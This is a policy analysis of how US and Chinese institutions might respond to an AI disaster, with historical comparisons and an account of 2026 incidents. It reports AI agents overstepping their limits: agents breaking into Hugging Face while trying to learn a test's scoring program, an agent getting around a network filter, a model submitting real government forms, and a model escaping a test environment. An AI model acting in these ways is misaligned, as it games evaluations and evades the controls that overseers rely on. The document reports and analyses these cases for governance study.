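These three disasters are a biased sample. People remember them partly because they led to new institutions, so a list of famous disasters makes new institutions look like the normal result. Suppose that 30% of serious incidents lead to a new body, and that people remember 90% of those incidents but only 20% of the others. New bodies would then follow about 66% of the remembered incidents (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14)), more than twice the true rate. The figures are invented, but the direction of the error is clear. Forecasts based on these cases will probably overestimate how much would change after an AI disaster.

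A little-remembered near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977 exposed the fault that caused the Three Mile Island accident two years later, but it changed almost nothing. A similar chain of events began at Davis-Besse, and an operator stopped the leak in time by closing another valve. The Kemeny Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had effectively given other plants a warning that could have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania. An engineer had also drafted a warning that year that operators could misread the signs of a small leak, but the draft stayed in bureaucratic channels until after the accident.

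The breach at the credit agency Equifax in 2017 exposed personal data on about 147 million Americans, close to half the population. The attackers used a software flaw that could have been fixed two months earlier. The chief executive left, Congress held hearings and the company agreed to pay up to $700 million. A later law made it free to freeze a credit file. Senators had proposed a data security regulator, but Congress didn't create one, and Equifax kept its business. In February 2020, 29 months after the company announced the breach, the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with it. By then, blaming a foreign enemy could no longer lead to much institutional change.

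Deaths alone don't explain the difference. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, more than died on the Deepwater Horizon. Obama ordered a review, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued stricter rules for chemical plants in January 2017. The next administration delayed the rules and then repealed many of them, and no new agency was created. Federal investigators disagreed about whether someone had started the fire deliberately, so there was no agreed attacker or mistake to respond to.

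The three famous cases seem to share a danger that lasted. Television showed oil pouring from the Macondo well for weeks. Families in Pennsylvania waited days to hear whether they should leave, and after 9/11 Americans expected another attack. At Equifax and in West, Texas, the damage was over by the time most people heard of it. With so few cases this is only a guess, but if lasting danger is what changes institutions, AI agents still loose on the internet would change them more than a three-day payments outage, even if the outage cost more.

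### Speed, number of firms and military value

Frontier AI changes much faster than reactors or oil rigs. The lead in model capability has typically changed hands every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change five or six times in the nine months it took the utilities to set up INPO, and about 24 times in the 39 months it took to create the Director of National Intelligence. A body designed around one model's failure would open after people had stopped using that model. This favours institutions that already exist, mainly the White House, the NSA and the labs. But fast progress could also bring a second and third incident before Congress lost interest, which would give new regulators and outside auditors a better chance.

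Dozens of utilities had to agree to create INPO, and in principle a handful of American labs could create a similar body much more easily. Each lab would also have good reason to, if Trout is right that one lab's disaster would hurt them all. But having so few labs also makes it easier for a president to bring their leaders together in one room, as Trump did in September.

Rivalry between the labs is a bigger obstacle to a voluntary inspectorate than their number. Utilities had their own territories, lost no customers by sharing safety lessons and could often recover the cost of safety from ratepayers. Carter had urged electricity price regulators to let them recover it promptly, as Lee reminded the NRC. Labs only a few weeks ahead of or behind each other would be much more reluctant to let a competitor's engineer inspect their systems, even one on loan to a neutral institute. Open-weight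 and foreign developers would probably stay outside. A voluntary inspectorate therefore looks less promising for AI than it was for nuclear power, unless the government makes membership a condition of a licence or insurance.

Military value is the largest difference. The navy had its own reactors, so a long pause in licensing commercial plants did little harm to national defence. The NSA uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in military networks, and the armed forces have signed contracts for others. After an accident, the Defense Department would probably argue for keeping the models running and for more say over them. The start of the nuclear age may be a closer parallel. In 1946, less than a year and a half after the first atomic bomb, Congress gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in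 1954. The parallel is imperfect, because Congress was responding to a weapon rather than an accident or attack, and because the government had built the nuclear industry itself and had no private owners to displace.

AI's military value would make it harder to stop development for long. In December 1979, when oil was expensive and petrol was short, President Carter rejected a lengthy moratorium on nuclear power, even though it had little military importance as an energy source. "We do not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power," he said. A president who feared falling behind China could argue much the same against a long halt in AI training.

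## How Washington responded to the incidents of 2026

No president has ordered a general halt to AI training. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two companies paused parts of their own training. Washington spent the autumn working out its response. The months from July to early December are the first real test of the forecasts, although these incidents were far milder than the disasters most forecasters had in mind.

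### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, and lasted until July 13. The agents should have been isolated, but METR's investigation, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was a misalignment accident.

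Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and admitted responsibility the next day. On August 26, OpenAI, Redwood Research and METR published reports. The main public accounts therefore came from the company at fault and two private groups that needed its records to see what the agents had done.

### The companies' own pauses

According to Reuters, OpenAI said on August 7 that it had paused internal work on its next flagship model, Astra, where that work did not meet stricter controls. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

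The broadest pause came in September. On September 20 an agent in training got around a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

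OpenAI made all these decisions about stopping and release without a public government order. It also decided when to end the August pauses, and it didn't need outside approval to resume.

### Investigations in Congress and at the FTC

Some of Washington's first moves after the break-in continued work that was already under way. Trump's June order had created the classified review of new models, and officials briefed the labs on the finished framework on August 4. A day later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with the companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and tech companies were pitching ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts.

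In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, so it should not be counted as an effect of the break-in.

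### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and an order he signed the same day told federal agencies to use it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

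1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

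The last part of the first promise covers what went wrong at Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single method of testing. The six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor who uses a different method, which would make the findings hard to compare. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and none of the four commitments gives the government a right to see their work. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres supply much of Anthropic's computing power, did not sign.

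The accord could still gain legal force. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Even without a new law, the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a lab that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a case.

On December 3 members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and, according to CNA, to announce by then how they would detect models entering systems in unexpected ways. They committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. These are the first parts of the accord that outsiders can easily check.

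### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, surprising Silicon Valley and Congress. Four people in the technology sector told Politico that the industry had received no broad notice (N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju*). Several influential Republican senators had not known about it beforehand either (UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*).

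| Leader | Role in the Force | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Director of National Intelligence |
| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Under secretary of war for research and engineering |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | Chairman of the FTC |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | Head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce |

The other members include Vance, Hegseth and officials from the NSA and the health department. Two outsiders advise the group, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice on national security and the investor David Sacks on technology. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, even though it issued the June directive against Anthropic's models and houses CAISSI, the government's civilian testing centre.

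The White House released few details at first, so most of what is known about the Force's charter comes from copies that Politico and the Wall Street Journal obtained. Under the charter, the Force must recommend how government and industry can prepare for threats from AI, including threats to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It must also report on civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. It may consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. UA.News mentions automated alerts as another possibility.

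The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can then extend the Force's work or move its functions to another agency.

Published accounts of the charter describe no power for the Force to approve, delay or stop a model. The Force can look for ways to improve the government's response under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its power depends on what its members can already do in their own jobs. Hegseth can exclude a supplier from military work, Ferguson's agency can investigate a company, and the NSA's director decides which models the classified review covers. The Force could help them act together, which might matter a lot in an emergency. But Ferguson now helps lead a body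 that works with the labs while his agency investigates them.

### What the Force has done

The Force's first case was mild. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had been given a practice copy of a government form to fill in during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

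At the October 15 meeting, the Force assigned Michael to design a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) to the government. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Stan). The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

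Michael's assignment could be the most important of these steps. A lab now usually gives the first account of what its model did. If labs had to report incidents to Michael's office, the Department of War would have an early account of every incident, before any independent investigator or court. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record, but a record held by one department would not be shared. Anthropic would also be reporting its failures to a department that calls it a supply-chain risk and is defending that label in court. Even an honest lab might then describe its incidents as narrowly as the rules allowed.

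In November Clayton also began filling in as national cyber director, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Trump had removed Sean Cairncross, who was supposed to run the working group on the accord with Clayton. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent replacement, subject to Senate confirmation. The White House also lifted hiring limits at CISA, which plans to add 200 essential staff and expects at least 400 more, a real gain for a civilian agency that had lost about a third of its people.

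The Pentagon's AI office, which reports to Michael, changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November. The new name did not affect its programmes or contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so counting it among the new institutions of 2026 would overstate the response.

### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department announced its task force on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, though the memorandum behind it is dated October 13. Stanley Woodward, who had earlier offered to meet labs with antitrust concerns, leads the task force with Stephen Weiss (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Both report to Attorney General Todd Blanche.

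The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases, recommend priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance, and deal with the Force on the department's behalf. Prosecutors notify the task force about their cases when it asks. National Law Review expects this to slow investigations, and notes that it gives companies' lawyers another place to argue for their clients.

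The task force's focus on foreign states and lawbreakers suits misuse attacks. It is much less useful after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, unless prosecutors can show that the company broke the law. The memorandum also folds in a task force the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeeded, fewer independent bodies would have a say over the labs.

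### Who gained from each step

The table shows which party gained most from each step and what it gained. These entries are judgments, particularly for the accord, which helped both the labs and the White House.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who gained most | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | Reports on the break-in | Outside evaluators | Access to evidence, with OpenAI's consent |
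| August to September | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Labs | Continued control over stopping and release |
| Early September | Hawley's inquiry | Congress | A way to question one company |
| September 29 | The accord | Labs | Auditors and standards of their own choosing |
| September 30 | Confirmation of the FTC's investigation | FTC | Little, since the investigation was already running |
| October 4 | Creation of the Force | White House and intelligence | Coordination of AI policy |
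| October 15 | Michael's reporting system | Pentagon | Early information, if labs provide it |
| October 16 | Voluntary incident practices | Intelligence, with two civilian agencies | Influence over good practice |
| November 5 | Justice Department task force | Justice | Central oversight of AI cases |
| November | Clayton's temporary cyber post | Intelligence | A second White House role for its director |
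| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | Outside evaluators | A date by which labs should hire auditors |

Federal agencies gained the most from six of the 11 steps, but none gave anyone outside the companies the final say on whether a lab trains, releases, stops or uses a model.

### Comparing the result with the four outcomes

The executive branch did not take control of frontier AI. Trump gained a body that reports to him and a public commitment from six companies, but he didn't order any lab to stop after the break-in. His administration's most forceful action of the year came a month earlier, when a June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The break-in drew a milder response, though it was arguably more alarming. One likely reason is that officials could use export controls to address worries about foreign users, but had no clear legal tool for an accident inside a company's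 own tests.

Military or intelligence control is the scenario closest to what has happened, judging by who holds the posts. The director of national intelligence chairs the Force, the NSA is a member, and a Pentagon official is designing the reporting system. But there is no public evidence that any of these officials approves releases, so control over decisions does not appear to have moved.

No designated lab emerged. The accord bound all six signatories to the same terms, and OpenAI signed it alongside its rivals two months after admitting responsibility for the break-in. Control did not disperse either. METR, Redwood and the future auditors gained access or work, but labs can ignore their findings, and Congress passed no law to stop them.

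The incidents also gave little support to the idea that accidents strengthen regulators. Although the agents had acted without orders, new roles went mainly to intelligence, defence and justice officials. Civilian regulators got only a share of the work on some voluntary guidance and a promise of more staff at CISA. This is roughly what one would expect in a country without an AI regulator, since officials gave the new work to existing departments.

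Five months have passed without a takeover, which lowers the chance that one will follow. The IAPS workshop's answers imply about a 45% chance of a government-led project after a major incident, assuming that an incident had a 50% chance of happening and doubled the chance of such a project. If half of such takeovers would begin within five months, the chance that one is still to come would be 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.55), or about 29%. If only a tenth would begin that early, the chance would be about 42%. The smaller change seems more reasonable, because after September 11 Congress took a little over two months to create the TSA but more than three years to create the post of director of national intelligence.

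Washington's quiet response to the 2026 incidents is weak evidence of how it would respond to a break-in that shut down hospitals, because nobody died in these incidents and the economic damage was small. With no grieving families on television, bank runs or need for emergency spending, neither the president nor Congress had to choose between a company and an angry public. The effect of any single event is also hard to isolate. The FTC's investigation came first, the classified review came from the June order, and the Force followed a series of disclosures, along with calls from industry leaders and lawmakers for a possible slowdown.

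### Three readings of the response

Some people see the start of a security takeover, and can point to the posts that went to intelligence and defence officials, the secret model reviews, and the clause that lets Wiles extend the Force. Supporters want a larger security role. Frances Townsend, who was President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, argued in December that the Force could strengthen national security (RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026)). But Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, not a career spy, and he became intelligence director only in August. He expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models of risk management, which sounds more like financial supervision than a wartime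 programme.

A second view is that the companies still regulate themselves, now with the government's endorsement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thinks self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust will also require collaboration with the government and others (*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). This view best fits events through early December, because the companies choose their auditors, set their own standards and decide when to pause. It explains less well why the Force publicly threatened companies over late reporting, or why the charter mentions a possible legal duty to report.

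The third reading is that these months were an interlude before the new Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to start investigating the companies. The timing somewhat supports this reading, since the Force's deadline falls nearly six weeks after the new Congress takes office on January 3. Its report may therefore mainly be the administration's opening position in a fight over legislation. But Trump can veto a bill, so the voluntary arrangements could continue long after the new Congress takes office.

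The three readings imply different events by mid-February. In a security takeover, officials would make reporting to Michael's office compulsory and Wiles would hand the Force's work to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Under self-regulation, the companies would hire auditors by December 31 and the public would learn little about what the auditors found. If this was an interlude, committees would demand the incident reports and the auditors' findings, and the administration would have to decide whether to hand them over.

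## China compared with the United States

Chinese officials already have many of the powers that the Super Intelligence Force might ask for in February. An incident in the United States could give the government lasting control over frontier models for the first time. In China, an incident would more likely shift decisions from one government body to another and leave AI companies with less freedom.

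### Who holds power in China before an incident

President Xi Jinping chairs the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, whose office also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of chatbots that could influence public opinion and register them with the CAC. The National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and the industry ministry guide investment and standards. In July 2026, state bodies began building a benchmark to test large models for problems such as data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

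China's security ministries also have some authority. Under the State Council's 2021 rules on critical infrastructure (*关键信息基础设施安全保护条例*), the police ministry supervises the protection of networks in finance, energy and transport, while the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, is one of 13 bodies that issued the Cyberspace Administration's 2021 cybersecurity review measures (*网络安全审查办法*), which let officials review a company's purchases and data handling for national security risks.

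Local governments and state funds own shares in some Chinese AI developers. In March 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the lab now called Z.ai. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Provinces also run their own AI policies. *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), from Guangdong's AI and robotics leading group office, lists 30 kinds of AI use that the province wants its factories, schools, hospitals and safety services to adopt.

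The Chinese state can undo a sale without a disaster to justify it. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. A security review led by China's planning agency reversed the deal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Train | The company decides | The company decides, but officials influence its access to computing power |
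| Release | The company decides after a voluntary review | Public services need registration, and since October so do exports of the most advanced model technology |
| Stop | The company decides | The cyberspace regulator can suspend a public service |
| Use | The company sets the terms, within its contracts and export rules | The company sets the terms, within much tighter content rules |

All the Chinese bodies answer to the Party leadership, so control shared among 13 ministries and agencies is not dispersed.

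### What Chinese rules say would happen

Article 4 of China's emergency response law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, revised by the NPC Standing Committee in 2024) puts the Party in charge of every emergency. The details are in the national emergency plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), which the CPC Central Committee and State Council issued in February 2025 to replace one from 2005. The plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of things for officials to monitor, near food safety and unusual movements in financial markets. It names no lead agency for an AI disaster.

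Suppose the three-day payments outage happened in China. The plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents, and the cyberspace regulator coordinates the response. If criminals caused the outage, the police ministry would also have a claim to that role, since it coordinates the response to major crimes and terrorism. The provincial party committee and government would normally direct the first response, even to a very serious incident. In the gravest cases, the Party's central leadership and the State Council (the cabinet) make the decisions. They can set up a national command body that includes departments of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces.

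Chinese officials could requisition companies' property, with compensation later. A team sent or authorised by the central authorities would investigate, and its findings would decide who was punished. China has therefore already settled much of what American officials would have to improvise. But the leaders who managed the emergency would also choose the investigators, so they could easily suppress an unwelcome finding about the cause.

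*National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's translation of Chinese rules in force since November 2025, gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident, central government bodies two hours and other network operators four. Operators that don't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. They must file a full analysis, including who was responsible, within 30 days of resolving the incident. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the exposure of more than a million people's personal data as an example of an incident large enough to report.

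These rules would not cover some of the most worrying AI accidents. They define an incident as harm to networks, systems or data that damages the country, society or economy. A lab that found a copy of its model running on outside computers would have no clear duty to report it if nothing had been damaged yet. The registration system has a similar gap, because it covers services offered to the Chinese public and exempts models still under development. The regulator might learn of a break-in during an internal test, like those at Irregular, only after it had damaged somebody's network.

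Chinese regulators have been filling some gaps with guidance. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third version of the country's AI safety framework, published in September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models. The first two versions were advice without penalties. Mills also reports that the regulator punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking rules on labelling AI content. Those rules cover what a model produces, which Chinese regulators have policed far longer than what a model does on its own.

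### Who gained after earlier Chinese crises

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into a stalled one near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then failed to show that the track was occupied. The government slowed trains and suspended approval of new lines. In December, State Council investigators blamed badly designed equipment and the railway ministry's lax checks. Officials abolished the ministry in March 2013. An agency under the transport ministry took over its regulatory work, and a new state company took over its trains, staff and debts.

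The crash was only one cause. The railway minister had lost his job over corruption five months before it, and reformers had wanted to merge the ministry since at least 2008. But the crash probably weakened the ministry's defenders.

Chinese regulators acted against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 without a disaster to prompt them. They stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, ten days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. In July 2021 the cyberspace regulator began a security review of Didi, a ride-hailing company, two days after it listed in New York, and soon ordered app stores to remove its app. Before the Didi case, security reviews covered only purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. New measures extended the reviews to data handling by online platforms and gave the securities regulator a role in them.

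| Event | Who gained | Months to the main change |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated baby milk, 2008 | The health ministry, and a state-owned rival that bought the failed dairy's main assets | 5 |
| Wenzhou crash, 2011 | The transport ministry and a new state railway company | 19 |
| COVID-19, from the Wuhan lockdown | A new national disease control agency | 15 |
| Halt to Ant's listing, 2020 | The central bank, which took over supervision of the whole group | 5 |
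| Didi review, 2021 | The cyberspace and securities regulators | 5 |

A central state body gained power in every case, and no case produced an independent investigator or an industry inspectorate like INPO. The sample has the same bias as the American one. After explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, courts convicted 49 people, but the national work safety regulator remained in place until a general reorganisation in 2018.

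The Wenzhou train crash may be a warning to the cyberspace regulator. If a chatbot it had registered caused a disaster, other ministries could argue that it had failed and ask for its powers. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the railway ministry ran the trains as well as regulating them, whereas the cyberspace regulator belongs to a Party commission that Xi chairs.

### The Cairo Review's forecast

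*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, predicts that Washington would extend its control over AI labs in stages. Officials would first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, then tie the labs into classified work. The government would seriously consider seizing the labs only if those stages disappointed it or a crisis struck. Beijing can already do most of this, so the essay prefers the term "state steering" for China.

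The table pairs the essay's four triggers for Washington with its five for Beijing.

| Kind of trigger | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model crosses a recognised threshold, for example in hacking or biology | One lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance |
| Lost oversight | Officials learn too late about a training run or a jump in ability | Labs rely on foreign computing power or capital in unacceptable ways |
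| Military | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | War or an acute crisis, or sanctions that threaten access to chips |
| Rivalry | A Chinese breakthrough or similar shock | An American breakthrough while Chinese firms' incentives differ from the state's |
| Disaster | None listed | A major safety or political incident |

In the essay, a disaster is a separate trigger only for Beijing, but the final list of conditions for outright seizure, which applies to both countries, includes a catastrophic cyber or biological incident. Even after a trigger, the writer expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, a stronger Party presence inside the company, compulsory government access, control of computing power and limits on foreign use. Formal nationalization would follow only if these measures failed.

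On this account, Beijing's main reason for restraint is that seizing a lab could ruin it. The best engineers might leave, and the rest would spend their time satisfying officials. On the same account, China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, yet closer than the United States to running its labs in practice.

Events since then mostly support the essay. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the weights and source code of the most powerful models. According to ChinaTalk, this would cover any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks in the world's top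 ten on some measure. The essay's list of first moves included both licensing and limits on foreign use, and China proposed them before it had a major incident.

The three tests cover very different models. By late October no released Chinese model had met the first, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing power it requires. If the computing power used for training tripled every year, Chinese models would get there in about 18 months. Four Chinese models already met the second. The third is the vaguest and gives officials the most discretion, because rankings disagree and a model could make one of the top tens by being good in a single narrow area.

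The essay emphasizes security and the state's need to oversee its labs. ChinaTalk's analysts instead describe the export list as a way to use other countries' dependence on Chinese technology, as Beijing has done with rare earths. They also see protecting intellectual property as a main purpose of the rules for frontier models. If ChinaTalk is right, Beijing may tighten its control as readily when its models succeed abroad as after a disaster.

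The companies reacted before the comment period had ended. Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is strong evidence for steering, since a draft rule and some official statements were apparently enough to change what the companies released. It also somewhat weakens the essay's argument that American intervention makes Chinese open models look more dependable, because foreign users now have to wonder whether Beijing will allow the next model to be released.

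### Four outcomes, and the effect of open models

A takeover by the top leadership would change less in China than in the United States, because China's leaders already have the authority and would only be using it more directly. They might take decisions about one lab away from the cyberspace regulator or a province. Open weights would limit the effect of a takeover. Xi could order Moonshot to close its service the same day, but copies of Kimi K3 on computers abroad, and many inside China, would keep running.

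Military or security control is less likely to follow from an accident than from a war. A Cairo Review article found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, unlike their American counterparts. Open models help explain this, because the Chinese army can download a lab's model without a contract. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. If labs stopped publishing their best weights, the army would have a reason to demand access.

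China has experience with national champions, but it tends to choose several. In 2017 the science ministry asked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms in separate fields, such as self-driving cars and speech. Open publication makes it hard to keep one lab ahead, since rivals can study and adapt its models. Export licences could reverse this. One company could win the foreign customers, without any announcement, if it got licences quickly while the others waited. For now the draft makes this less likely, because it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports.

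Dispersal looks like the least likely outcome in China. Provinces compete with each other, so a lab that clashes with Beijing's city government might get money and computing power from Hangzhou or Shenzhen. After a disaster, though, provincial leaders would compete to obey the central government. Open models spread AI widely but give nobody a veto, so after an incident the state could tighten its control of the labs and still be unable to control the models they had already published.

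### How an incident in one country changes control in the other

The Chinese draft came after a summer of break-ins by American models. The commerce ministry justified it partly by the risk that non-state attackers would use AI against infrastructure and government systems. The American incidents may therefore already have led China to tighten control, though ChinaTalk's commercial explanation is also consistent with the timing.

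Influence in the other direction is harder to trace, but incidents involving Chinese models are possible causes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. Washington can't send Moonshot an order like the one Anthropic received in June. It can only restrict American companies that use Chinese models or limit what China can buy.

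An attack that Washington blamed on Beijing would strengthen the president and the NSA at home, but it could also lead Beijing to tighten its control of Chinese labs. Washington might respond with sanctions that threatened the labs' access to chips, and the Cairo Review article lists such sanctions among the triggers for tighter control. Chinese officials would then draw their labs closer to the state, and American officials would take this as proof that the labs had always been part of it. The article describes this kind of misreading as the biggest danger.

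China could also misread an American accident. If an American lab's agents escaped a test and got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have good reason to suspect an intelligence operation and to treat the lab's claim of an accident as a cover story, because, according to the essay, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

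Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The American announcement calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed keeping it under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

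Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announcements do not let either government stop the other's model. The channel is meant to prevent mistakes about who did what, so it would affect control of AI mainly by helping to establish who was responsible for an incident.

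Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested sending one when an agent gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, the Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

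Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. China is ahead on this because it already requires operators to report damaging cyber incidents within hours, while in the United States Emil Michael has been assigned to design a reporting system. On November 17, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement covers how AI is used, and neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping to it.

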